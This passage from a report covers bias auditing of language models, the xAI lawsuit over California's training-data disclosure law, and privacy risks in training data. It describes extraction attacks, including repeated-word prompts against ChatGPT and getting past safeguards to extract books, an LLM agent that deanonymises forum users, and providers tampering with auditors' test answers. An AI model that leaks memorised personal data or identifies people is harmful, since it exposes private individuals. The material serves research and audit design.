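| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
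| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

### Do associations predict decisions?

A model that writes "black" after "agony" in a word list might still treat Black applicants fairly, and the hiring tests suggest that many models do. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed this objection in an earlier version of their paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, by having the models make small decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The association score predicted these decisions better than older measures, which rely on how a model represents words internally.

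The link Bai and colleagues found between the word tests and the decisions may not extend to a yes-or-no decision about a job applicant. They designed the decisions to match the word tests, and chose comparisons that would not seem socially sensitive.

The test may be a better guide to a model's training data than to its decisions. Apsel and Jones describe a growing view among psychologists that the human version of the test reflects which words and ideas appear together in a person's surroundings more than it reflects personal prejudice. Simple programs that learn only which words occur together in ordinary text produce similar associations. This is a flaw in a test of a person's character, but it is useful for auditing training data. However, Claude's score fell by more than two-thirds when it reasoned first, with no change in its training data, so the score cannot be a direct measurement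 of the text.

### Data, adjustment or prompt?

To find out which stage of training caused a bias, a tester needs the base model, the version from before the later adjustment. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of ten open models. The researchers gave each model a vacancy and two applicants, and varied one applicant's name and graduation year. The table shows how three gaps in the chance of an interview changed between the two versions.

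| Model | Comparison | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Black against white | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Granite 4 | Black against white | −6.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Granite 4 | Older against younger | 0.0 points | −10.0 points |

Testing only a finished model can mislead people about what it learned from its original text. The finished Gemma 3 shows almost no racial gap, although the original text had taught it one. Granite 4's penalty on older applicants appeared only after it had learned from the original text, but a test of the finished model would not reveal that. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after adjustment. In Olmo, a model whose developer publishes its intermediate versions, most of this change came when the model learned to imitate example answers. Those examples are also training data, so the data may well have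 caused the change, but through the example answers rather than the original text, which most people would suspect.

Both stages of training can contribute to the same bias. African American English is scarce in web collections such as C4, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the models used to score answers during later training often mark it down. Some biases may not come from training at all. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can form new biases through trial and error.

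The prompt also affects the results, since Karvonen and Marks produced large gaps without changing the models. Outsiders can vary the prompt, but companies rarely give them the base versions of leading commercial models.

### Was a particular text in the data?

Membership inference tests only whether a given item was in the training data, so it cannot uncover an unknown bias. But if an auditor already knows that a public dataset is skewed, membership inference can help show whether a model was trained on that dataset.

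Tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text usually measure the model's loss, which is the penalty for error that training reduces. An unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. Clichés and common phrases also have a low loss, so better tests compare the model's loss with that of a similar model that was not trained on the text. Many commercial services hide the probabilities needed to calculate the loss.

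These tests work poorly on large language models, whose training often includes a text only once among billions. Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the tests barely beat guessing in most cases, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried a much more compute-intensive method, which involves training many comparison models. In realistic conditions it still scored below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

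Testing a whole dataset works better than testing a single text, because many weak signals add up. Suppose a test flags 10% of the texts that a model trained on and 5% of other texts. If a text had an even chance of being in the data, a flag raises that chance only to 67%. But among 1,000 texts from the same source, the test would flag about 100 if the model had trained on them and about 50 if it hadn't. Chance typically moves the count of 50 by only about seven.

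The calculation assumes that the two sets of texts are otherwise alike, but often they are not. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of comparing books published before 2020, which the model trained on, with books published after 2023, which it did not. A program could separate the two groups by vocabulary and topic, even with no information from the model. The paper corrects for this by estimating how well the texts alone predict their group, but the correction needs enough overlap between the groups. A positive result is therefore not proof, and its strength as evidence depends on the comparison. A long passage that a model repeats word for word is much stronger evidence, though it raises privacy problems of its own.

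Access to the model's internals allows other methods. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) looked for the accidental links between keywords and labels that a model picks up from a particular dataset. They trained a separate model on that dataset, recorded the links it learned, and checked whether the audited model had similar ones. On average, this beat the standard tests, but they tried it only on text classifiers, and the auditor must already have a copy of the dataset.

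### The case for more than black-box access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see more than a model's inputs and outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they may miss rare failures and cannot tell how far their results generalise. A commercial system may also combine a model with filters and hidden instructions, and its outputs do not show which part caused a problem. Explanations based on outputs alone can be misleading, and they give developers little help in fixing problems.

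Auditors with access to the model's internals can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently, study how the model represents a concept, and retrain it to bring out hidden behaviour. If they also have the data, code and internal test results, they know where to look for problems. Companies worry that such access would leak their secrets, and Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to limit that risk.

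Karvonen and Marks's work supports this argument. Their black-box test showed that models treated anonymous applicants differently depending on whether a résumé mentioned a historically Black college. Outputs alone could not show whether the models were reacting to race or to something else about the college, such as its prestige. So the researchers used unrelated examples to find the pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black from white people, and set it to a neutral midpoint. The gap in treatment shrank substantially, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause. The same change reduced the gaps in their other hiring tests to below 2.5 points.

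### Hiding the test from the company

Black-box tests are also unreliable if the company knows which questions come from an auditor, because it can change its answers to those questions. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, then run the same searches and deleted the results. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and calculates how little cheating a company would need to deceive an auditor.

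Suppose an auditor sends a company 200 applications from men and 200 from women. Changing one answer moves one group's selection rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. The company can therefore hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing only two of the 400 answers. The auditor could include 20 applications whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. Even if the company cannot recognise them, the chance that it changes at least one is only 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%.

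Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the company cannot tell which answers count:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a set of applications much larger than the auditor needs.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a short digest, which prevents it from changing the answers later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers it wants with encrypted requests. The company's computers can process these requests without revealing to the company which answers the auditor chose.
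4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups and checks the answers that it already knew.

The company now has to falsify answers throughout the large set. It also has to leave a safety margin, because the gap in a hidden sample of 400 can easily differ by several points from the gap in the whole set. If it had to change 5% of the answers, it would be caught 64% of the time through the 20 known applications. The method requires a regulator that can make the company take part.

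### Bias probes

Companies also worry about giving honest answers because an auditor with enough of them can build a working copy of the model. Some auditing methods do this before they measure bias, which puts the company's trade secrets at risk. Other methods estimate only the gap between groups, but they need many answers and do not show where the gap comes from.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method between the two. A bias probe is a simple function that predicts how the model treats people in one group compared with people in another. The auditor learns the probe by questioning the model, choosing each new question based on the earlier answers. For the résumé model, a probe might show that the gap between men and women is concentrated among applicants with career breaks, without revealing how the model scores any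 particular applicant.

Ajarra and Basu show that many different models can fit the answers that a probe needs. They also prove that choosing a limited set of questions to identify the exact model belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. A version of their technique tolerates some false answers, as long as the company has less than a one-half chance of corrupting any given comparison.

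They still find a fundamental trade-off between confidentiality and reliable auditing. When a company's answers reveal less about its model, an auditor has less information to check them against, and the company can hide a bias more easily.

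## What does a company lose by publishing its training data?

If a company published its training data, anyone could search the data for bias instead of guessing from the model's answers, but competitors could use the data too. How much that would harm the company depends on what the dataset contains and how much detail the company releases. Companies also keep data secret because publishing it can attract lawsuits and because some licences forbid release.

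xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has made one of the most detailed public arguments for keeping training data secret. In December 2025 it sued to block California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data.

### What a rival could use

The list of sources is the easiest part to copy. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) uses legal data as an example. Most developers would think of court websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal site, or the Government Publishing Office. A developer could also assemble legal briefs that are not public. xAI argues that if competitors learned which sources they lacked, they would immediately try to get them.

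Proportions matter because developers show a model some sources more often than others. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, listed five sources with their sizes and weights. Filtered web pages made up 82% of the available text but 60% of the text used in training. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available text but 3% of that used in training, and the model went through it about three times. There are 92,378 ways to divide a training run among ten sources, even in steps of ten percentage points. Developers look for good proportions by training small models on different mixtures, and a rival that had the final proportions could skip much of that work.

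A rival could also apply a company's filtering rules to its own copy of the web. But most of the value of paid labels lies in the labels themselves. Suppose a developer pays experts $2 million for 50,000 worked physics answers, at $40 per answer. Releasing the answers would give them to a rival for free, whereas a description would tell the rival what to buy but still leave it to spend the $2 million.

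Licensed text can be expensive. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. A rival that learns of such a deal knows whom to approach, but it still needs its own licence. Conversations with a company's own users are harder to get because only that company has them. Synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, can pass on some of that model's abilities to a rival's model. The method for producing this data may be worth even more, because a rival could use the method to make as much text as it wants.

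| Part of the dataset | If the company releases the data | If it describes them in detail | If it gives only totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Saves collecting and cleaning it | Names sites the rival missed | Almost nothing |
| Proportions | Shows sizes, but not always how often the model saw each source | Saves experiments | A rough idea of scale |
| Filtering rules | Shows what survived, which hints at the rules | Rules the rival can apply | The share removed |
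| Paid labels | A free copy | Ideas for what to buy | A rough idea of the budget |
| Licensed data | Text the rival mostly cannot use lawfully | Names of owners to approach | Almost nothing |
| User data | Examples available nowhere else | What users ask for | Almost nothing |
| Synthetic data | Some of the abilities of the model that wrote it | A method for making more | How much the developer relies on it |

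xAI claims that even totals are valuable, because competitors who know the size of its datasets can work out what they lack. This seems weak. A total might tell a rival that xAI has more text, but not what the text is or where to find it.

Much of what an auditor needs would be of little use to a rival. In the résumé example, the hiring counts for men and women would show the gap and the definition of "suitable" as "hired by a manager" would help explain it, but neither would help another company build a better screening tool. Filtering rules are a harder case, because a company could reasonably regard its own filters as part of its proprietary method, yet an auditor would want details such as the word list that removed 42% of the African American English documents from C4.

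### When is a dataset a trade secret?

Under California law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Federal law uses nearly the same test. Neither law stops a rival from finding the same sources independently.

Large developers can usually meet the secrecy requirement. xAI says it uses confidentiality agreements for all employees, restricted storage, access only for people who need it and for as long as they need it, and simulated security breaches.

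The other requirement is harder to meet. A public web page is not a secret, but a novel combination of public information can be, according to a court decision that xAI cites. The owner must also describe the secret precisely enough to separate it from what everyone in the field knows, according to the marketing news site PPC Land's (2026) account of the case. "We train on public web pages" would be too general, because nearly every developer does that, but a specific list of obscure legal archives might be precise enough.

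To be a trade secret, a fact must be valuable because people who could profit from it do not know it. Being embarrassing is not enough. The company with the résumé data might lose customers if it published its impact ratio of 0.67, and a rival might mention the figure in a sales pitch. But the rival could not use it to improve its own product, so the ratio would be a weak candidate for trade secret protection.

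Publication permanently destroys a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation. xAI's first claim against California depends on that ruling.

### Lawsuits and licences

Companies also have a legal reason not to publish their training data. An author who does not know whether a developer used her book will find it hard to sue. US copyright law normally allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each registered work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100,000 registered books, damages would range from $75 million to $15 billion.

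In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed the sources of its training data and the share drawn from each. One source was Books3, a collection of pirated books, and a group of authors cited the paper when they sued Meta that July. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, said only that the text came from publicly available sources. The timing does not show that Meta gave less detail because of the lawsuit.

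The judge in that case ruled that training on the books was fair use, so Meta did not need permission. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have asked to appeal and say that other rulings conflict with his. The legal risk is still unclear. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that in another copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. A judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

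Competitive and legal motives give a company reasons to hide different things. Every large developer already knew about Books3, so admitting its use would tell rivals almost nothing but could matter a great deal in court. Disclosing the exact proportions of public-domain sources could tell rivals a great deal but would matter little in court. If a company hides both kinds of information, its motive may be competitive, legal, or both.

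Publication can also reveal illegal material. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to captioned images compiled by the organisation LAION. LAION withdrew the list and later released a cleaned version. It would have avoided the scandal if it had kept the links private, but the material would probably have stayed in the dataset.

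Licences can rule out publication even when a company is willing. Permission to train on a newspaper's archive does not usually include permission to distribute copies of it. Republishing a web page may also infringe copyright, even if training on it did not. Some developers instead publish links, or code that rebuilds the dataset, although pages disappear over time. A company can usually still describe data that it cannot release, unless the contract also requires the deal to be kept confidential.

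### xAI's claims against California

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, but not the data itself. It covers models released since January 2022. The summaries must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and any cleaning.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) reported. The next day it posted a brief summary which, it says, reveals no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

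The first of xAI's three claims was that California was taking its trade secrets without paying for them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that such a claim depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law at the time. xAI began building models in early 2023, before a legislator introduced the bill in January 2024, so it can say that it had no warning when it chose the data for Grok-1. The argument is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released after the governor signed the bill in September 2024, although their data are probably worth more to a rival.

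xAI's second claim was that the law violated its right to free speech by forcing it to publish statements about its products. It argued that customers care how a model performs, which its own test reports already show, and that only competitors would benefit from learning about the data. It also accused California of favouring some viewpoints, because the law exempts models used only for security, aircraft or national defence. Sokhansanj finds this last argument weak.

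The third claim was that the law is too vague. It does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI said it could not tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. This complaint has some merit, because the competitive harm depends heavily on the level of detail. A company would lose almost nothing by naming "public web data", but could lose a lot by naming every archive.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

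Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because it had disclosed only a little and California would not rule out enforcing its training-transparency law against the company. He also accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But his order said xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)*, 2026). xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, but had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way.

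A company has to describe a secret in order to protect it in court. Courts can reduce this problem by keeping evidence confidential, and xAI itself cites orders that protected AI training data in other lawsuits.

The free-speech claim came closest to succeeding. US courts give governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech than other speech. Judge Bernal thought the summaries probably count as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. For example, someone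 might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, because further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law demanded too much.

The judge also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage. The law lists what a summary must include, and xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

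### The argument over "implicit and explicit biases"

xAI also accused California of trying to influence what AI models say. It quoted a legislative analysis that referred to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and argued that companies might drop datasets that they feared the state would consider biased.

Judge Bernal answered that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a union organisation that supported the bill. No legislator had said it, and the law did not contain it. He found nothing in the law's text to suggest that the state wanted to change models' outputs. He wrote that some customers might avoid a model because they thought its data were politically slanted, but that they were entitled to take this into account.

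Bias was still part of the case for the bill. xAI points out that the same analysis said the documentation would help "identify and mitigate biases", and on appeal California has argued that the summaries help people see where a system's biases might come from. But as Sokhansanj notes, the law does not require companies to measure or correct bias. A law that did would be more useful for finding implicit bias, but it would also strengthen xAI's argument that the state was targeting viewpoints.

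### The appeal

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In May it argued that "consumer curiosity" is not a strong enough reason to compel speech, and that Judge Bernal had relied on speculation that California might later find a better one, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The dispute is partly about who must prove what. The state has to justify a restriction on commercial speech, but a company that wants an injunction has to show that it will probably win. When the evidence is thin, each side can say that the other has failed.

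California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The state also said that xAI had not identified any secret it would have to publish. A supporting brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 other groups and scholars compared the summaries to an ingredient label. The comparison works well for broad categories, because knowing that a biscuit contains flour does not help a rival bake it. It works less well for specific sources, because the name of an obscure archive might be most of the secret.

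A group of AI researchers told the court that problems such as representational bias "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone", as quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The limits of black-box tests support this claim. But a high-level summary of the training data would not reveal most implicit biases either, because those biases lie in counts and correlations that the summary does not include.

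xAI answered in September that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources to decide which data to gather, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and companies must still comply with the law in the meantime.

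xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding free-speech test, while California wants a more lenient test than the one Judge Bernal used. A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten AI safety reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably harm those laws less.

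### How large is the cost?

xAI predicted a "severe economic impact" but did not put a figure on it in its motion. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the summaries that California requires without suing, which suggests that brief descriptions cost little. They don't show what a detailed one would cost. Popular AI notes that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, which any competitor could have guessed.

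Some developers publish far more. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI releases the training data for its Olmo models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published the data mixture and training recipe for SmolLM3. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in 2025, along with code for rebuilding its training data.

These projects show that a developer can publish its training data and still build a capable model. The Allen Institute reported in 2025 that its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model performed nearly as well as a similar-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen series, after training on about a sixth as much text. But the projects are poor evidence of what OpenAI or xAI would lose by publishing theirs. None of the three organisations depends mainly on selling access to its own models, so none has much to lose if a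 competitor copies its data. Apertus trained partly on web text that Hugging Face had filtered and published. Hugging Face published the text so that others could use it, but commercial developers fear that kind of reuse. Open models remain behind the best commercial ones, although this could be because their developers have less computing power rather than worse data.

The largest companies now disclose less about their training data than they used to. In 2020, OpenAI published the size of every source in GPT-3's training data and its weight in the training mix. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

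A sceptic might say that companies start calling their data a trade secret when someone asks to see it. OpenAI once published dataset sizes voluntarily, yet xAI now describes the same kind of information as a valuable secret. A company also has little reason to limit its secrecy claims, because a broad claim protects it from lawsuits and embarrassment as well as competition.

The reply is that OpenAI had less to lose in 2020, when few companies sold large language models. Several companies now compete closely for customers, and a small advantage can be worth a great deal. The timing partly supports this, since OpenAI stopped publishing details ten months before the California bill existed. But artists had already sued the image-generator company Stability AI by then, so the legal motive could also explain the change. Competition and legal risk grew together, and the companies' silence alone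 doesn't show which mattered more.

Judge Bernal's demand for specifics helps somewhat to distinguish a real secret from an excuse, because a company that has to name the secret must also explain how a rival could use it. California's SB 53, a separate law on the safety of advanced models, lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must keep the full versions for five years and, as far as they can without revealing the secret, say what kind of information they removed and why.

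## What do the people in the data lose if it is published?

A company's training data may contain other people's job applications, medical records and private messages. The company can choose to give up its own trade secrets, but if it published these records, much of the harm would fall on the people in them. Deleting names does little to protect them. Removing other identifying details would protect them better, but auditors often need those details to find bias.

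### Removing names does not make records anonymous

In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts state agency gave researchers the health records of state employees without their names. The records included each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter list of the city of Cambridge, which showed the same three details next to each voter's name. Six voters had Governor William Weld's date of birth. Three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out the governor's medical records.

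Sweeney went on to estimate that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Philippe Golle later repeated the count with 2000 census data and got 63%.

Rough arithmetic shows why the share is so high. Two sexes and 80 years of birth dates make 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 combinations. In a ZIP code with 8,000 residents, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is about (1 − 1/58,400)⁷⁹⁹⁹, or 87%.

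Members of small groups are easier to single out. Suppose the published records give only each resident's year of birth, sex and ethnicity, and 80 of the 8,000 residents belong to a minority. There are now only 160 combinations of sex and birth year. A member of the majority shares theirs with about 50 others in the majority, but a member of the minority has a (1 − 1/160)⁷⁹, or 61%, chance of being the only person in the minority with theirs. Publishing the ethnicity column, which an auditor needs to look for bias, therefore exposes the minority most.

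Free text used to be safer than tables, because matching it to a person took hours of skilled work. Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can now do this cheaply. The researchers summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and account handles, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of the 338 users and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

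These users had not tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most people who post under a pseudonym. But job applicants do not try to hide either, and a résumé without a name still lists employers, dates and degrees. The researchers also tried their agent on partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had published. It correctly identified nine of them, as far as the researchers could tell by checking the matches by hand.

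### Published data cannot be recalled

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, through her searches for local services and people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file within days, but people had already copied it, and copies still circulate.

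If a company keeps a person's data private, that person can ask the company to delete it, and European law often gives them a right to have it deleted. Once the data is public, the company can delete only its own copy. If someone later invents a better way to identify people, the company cannot strengthen the protection on the other copies. For example, many of the Hacker News users wrote their posts before language models could search the web.

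### Models can repeat their training text

Keeping the data secret does not fully protect the people in it, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them. Recovering this text from a model is called extraction. Unlike membership inference, extraction reveals the text itself.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers had GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, generate 200,000 passages, then examined those that were most predictable to the model. This and similar methods turned up hundreds of passages copied word for word from the training data. Some were software licences that appear thousands of times on the web, but others came from a single document. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) describes a prompt that made GPT-2 produce one person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address.

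Three years later, researchers got ChatGPT to output training text by asking it to repeat a word endlessly. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

Later safeguards have not ended the problem. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 that extracted text of copyrighted books from four commercial models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Two of the models continued a book when simply asked to, while the other two did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, though a few recovered nearly all of one.

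Famous books appear many times on the web, so how well a model remembers them is a poor guide to how well it remembers a private person's details. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that repetition and larger model size both make memorisation more likely, and that rare or unique text is also vulnerable. Developers commonly delete repeated documents from their training data to reduce the risk. Researchers at Imperial College London found that removing exact duplicates does not reliably stop models from memorising sensitive information (Ntumba, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*).

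It is also hard to test whether a model has memorized short details. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that researchers usually count a passage as extracted only if it matches at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, of the training data, because a shorter match could be a coincidence. A phone number is much shorter than that, and a model can often guess an email address from a name and an employer without having memorized it.

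Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that most of the personal data models appear to leak is guessed from clues in the prompt. They gave a model with 13 billion parameters the text that came just before an email address or phone number in its training data. The model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers correctly. In many of these cases, the prompt contained a strong clue, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Without such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero. But the models tested were older and much smaller than today's best, and the largest repeated several times as many details as the smallest.

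Ordinary use also reveals less than a deliberate attack. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of three open models for matches with the models' outputs. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most three in 10,000 outputs were copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models often repeated as much as they did under attack, but most of that was licences, code and templates.

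In May 2026, a Gizmodo reporter described how ChatGPT gave out the reporter's old address and phone number. The reporter assumed the details came from training data, but the chatbot might have found them by searching the web. According to PPC Land, European data protection authorities do not automatically treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous. But extracting personal data from a model takes effort and usually yields fragments, while publishing the dataset would give everyone the complete records.

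### Measuring bias requires the most sensitive columns

Deleting the sex column from the résumé data would hide the hiring gap from auditors without stopping a model from using proxies for sex. Many companies never recorded ethnicity, religion or disability.

Privacy law often discourages companies from checking their data for bias. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer can usually check for a gender gap more easily than an ethnic one. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask applicants about race for most loans other than mortgages. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) describes a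 clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. A company that must avoid discrimination may therefore be unable to collect the data it needs to detect it.

The simplest solution, where the law allows it, is to ask people. Many will not answer, especially if they fear that the company will use the answer against them. Suppose the company surveys applicants after making its decisions. All the men reply, and so do the 800 women it hired, but only half of the 3,200 women it rejected do. The women's selection rate then appears to be 800 out of 2,400, or 33%, and the company seems to favour women over men.

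The company could instead guess each person's group. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sources of census data. For each ethnic group, it multiplies the share of people with the person's surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's members who live in the person's neighbourhood. It then scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. For someone with that surname in that neighbourhood, multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008 for Black and 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 for white. The probability that the person is Black is then 0.008/(0.008 + 0.006), or 57%.

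The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used this method to look for discrimination in car loans, and Meta adopted a version of it under a settlement over housing advertisements. It works less well when groups share surnames, as many Black and white Americans do, and it tends to misclassify Black people in mostly white neighbourhoods as white. It cannot identify disability or sexual orientation. The GDPR still applies to guesses. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation can also count as special-category data.

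A third option is for a separate organisation to hold the protected attributes. The company sends it the decisions, and the organisation matches them to people's groups and returns only totals. This keeps the attributes away from the people who make the decisions, but the matching can fail, and hackers may target the organisation. Totals can also reveal which group a person belongs to. If the organisation reports 50 applicants from one group on Monday and 51 on Tuesday, and only one person applied in between, the company knows that person belongs to that group.

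### How wrong guesses can hide a gap

Suppose 8,000 white people and 2,000 Black people apply for jobs at a company, which hires 30% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black applicants. The company does not record ethnicity, so an auditor guesses it from surnames and addresses. This method labels 30% of the Black applicants as white and 10% of the white applicants as Black, regardless of whether the company hired them.

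| | Applicants | Hired | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,000 | 2,400 | 30.0% |
| Black | 2,000 | 400 | 20.0% |
| Labelled white | 7,800 | 2,280 | 29.2% |
| Labelled Black | 2,200 | 520 | 23.6% |

The group labelled Black contains 1,400 Black applicants and 800 white ones, and the white applicants raise its selection rate. The 600 Black applicants labelled white slightly lower the selection rate of the group labelled white. The true impact ratio is 0.67, but the auditor calculates 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. More applicants would not correct the ratio, because they would be mislabelled at the same rate.

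Wrong guesses can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the 600 mislabelled Black applicants live in richer, mostly white areas and the company hired 210 of them, leaving 190 hires among the other 1,400. The auditor would then calculate a ratio of 0.64, worse than the true ratio. Jiahao Chen and colleagues found this kind of error in 2019 when they tested guessed ethnicity on US mortgage data.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them, but estimating them requires at least a sample of similar people who have stated their ethnicity.

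### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

The EU has made an exception to its privacy rules so that companies can look for bias. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally let providers (the companies that develop AI systems) use special-category data to find and correct bias in "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models and to deployers (the organisations that use them).

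The use must be "strictly necessary" for detecting or correcting bias. Outside the existing rule for providers of high-risk systems, the bias must also be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The law gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. A company that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

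- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company limits re-use of the sensitive data by technical means and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
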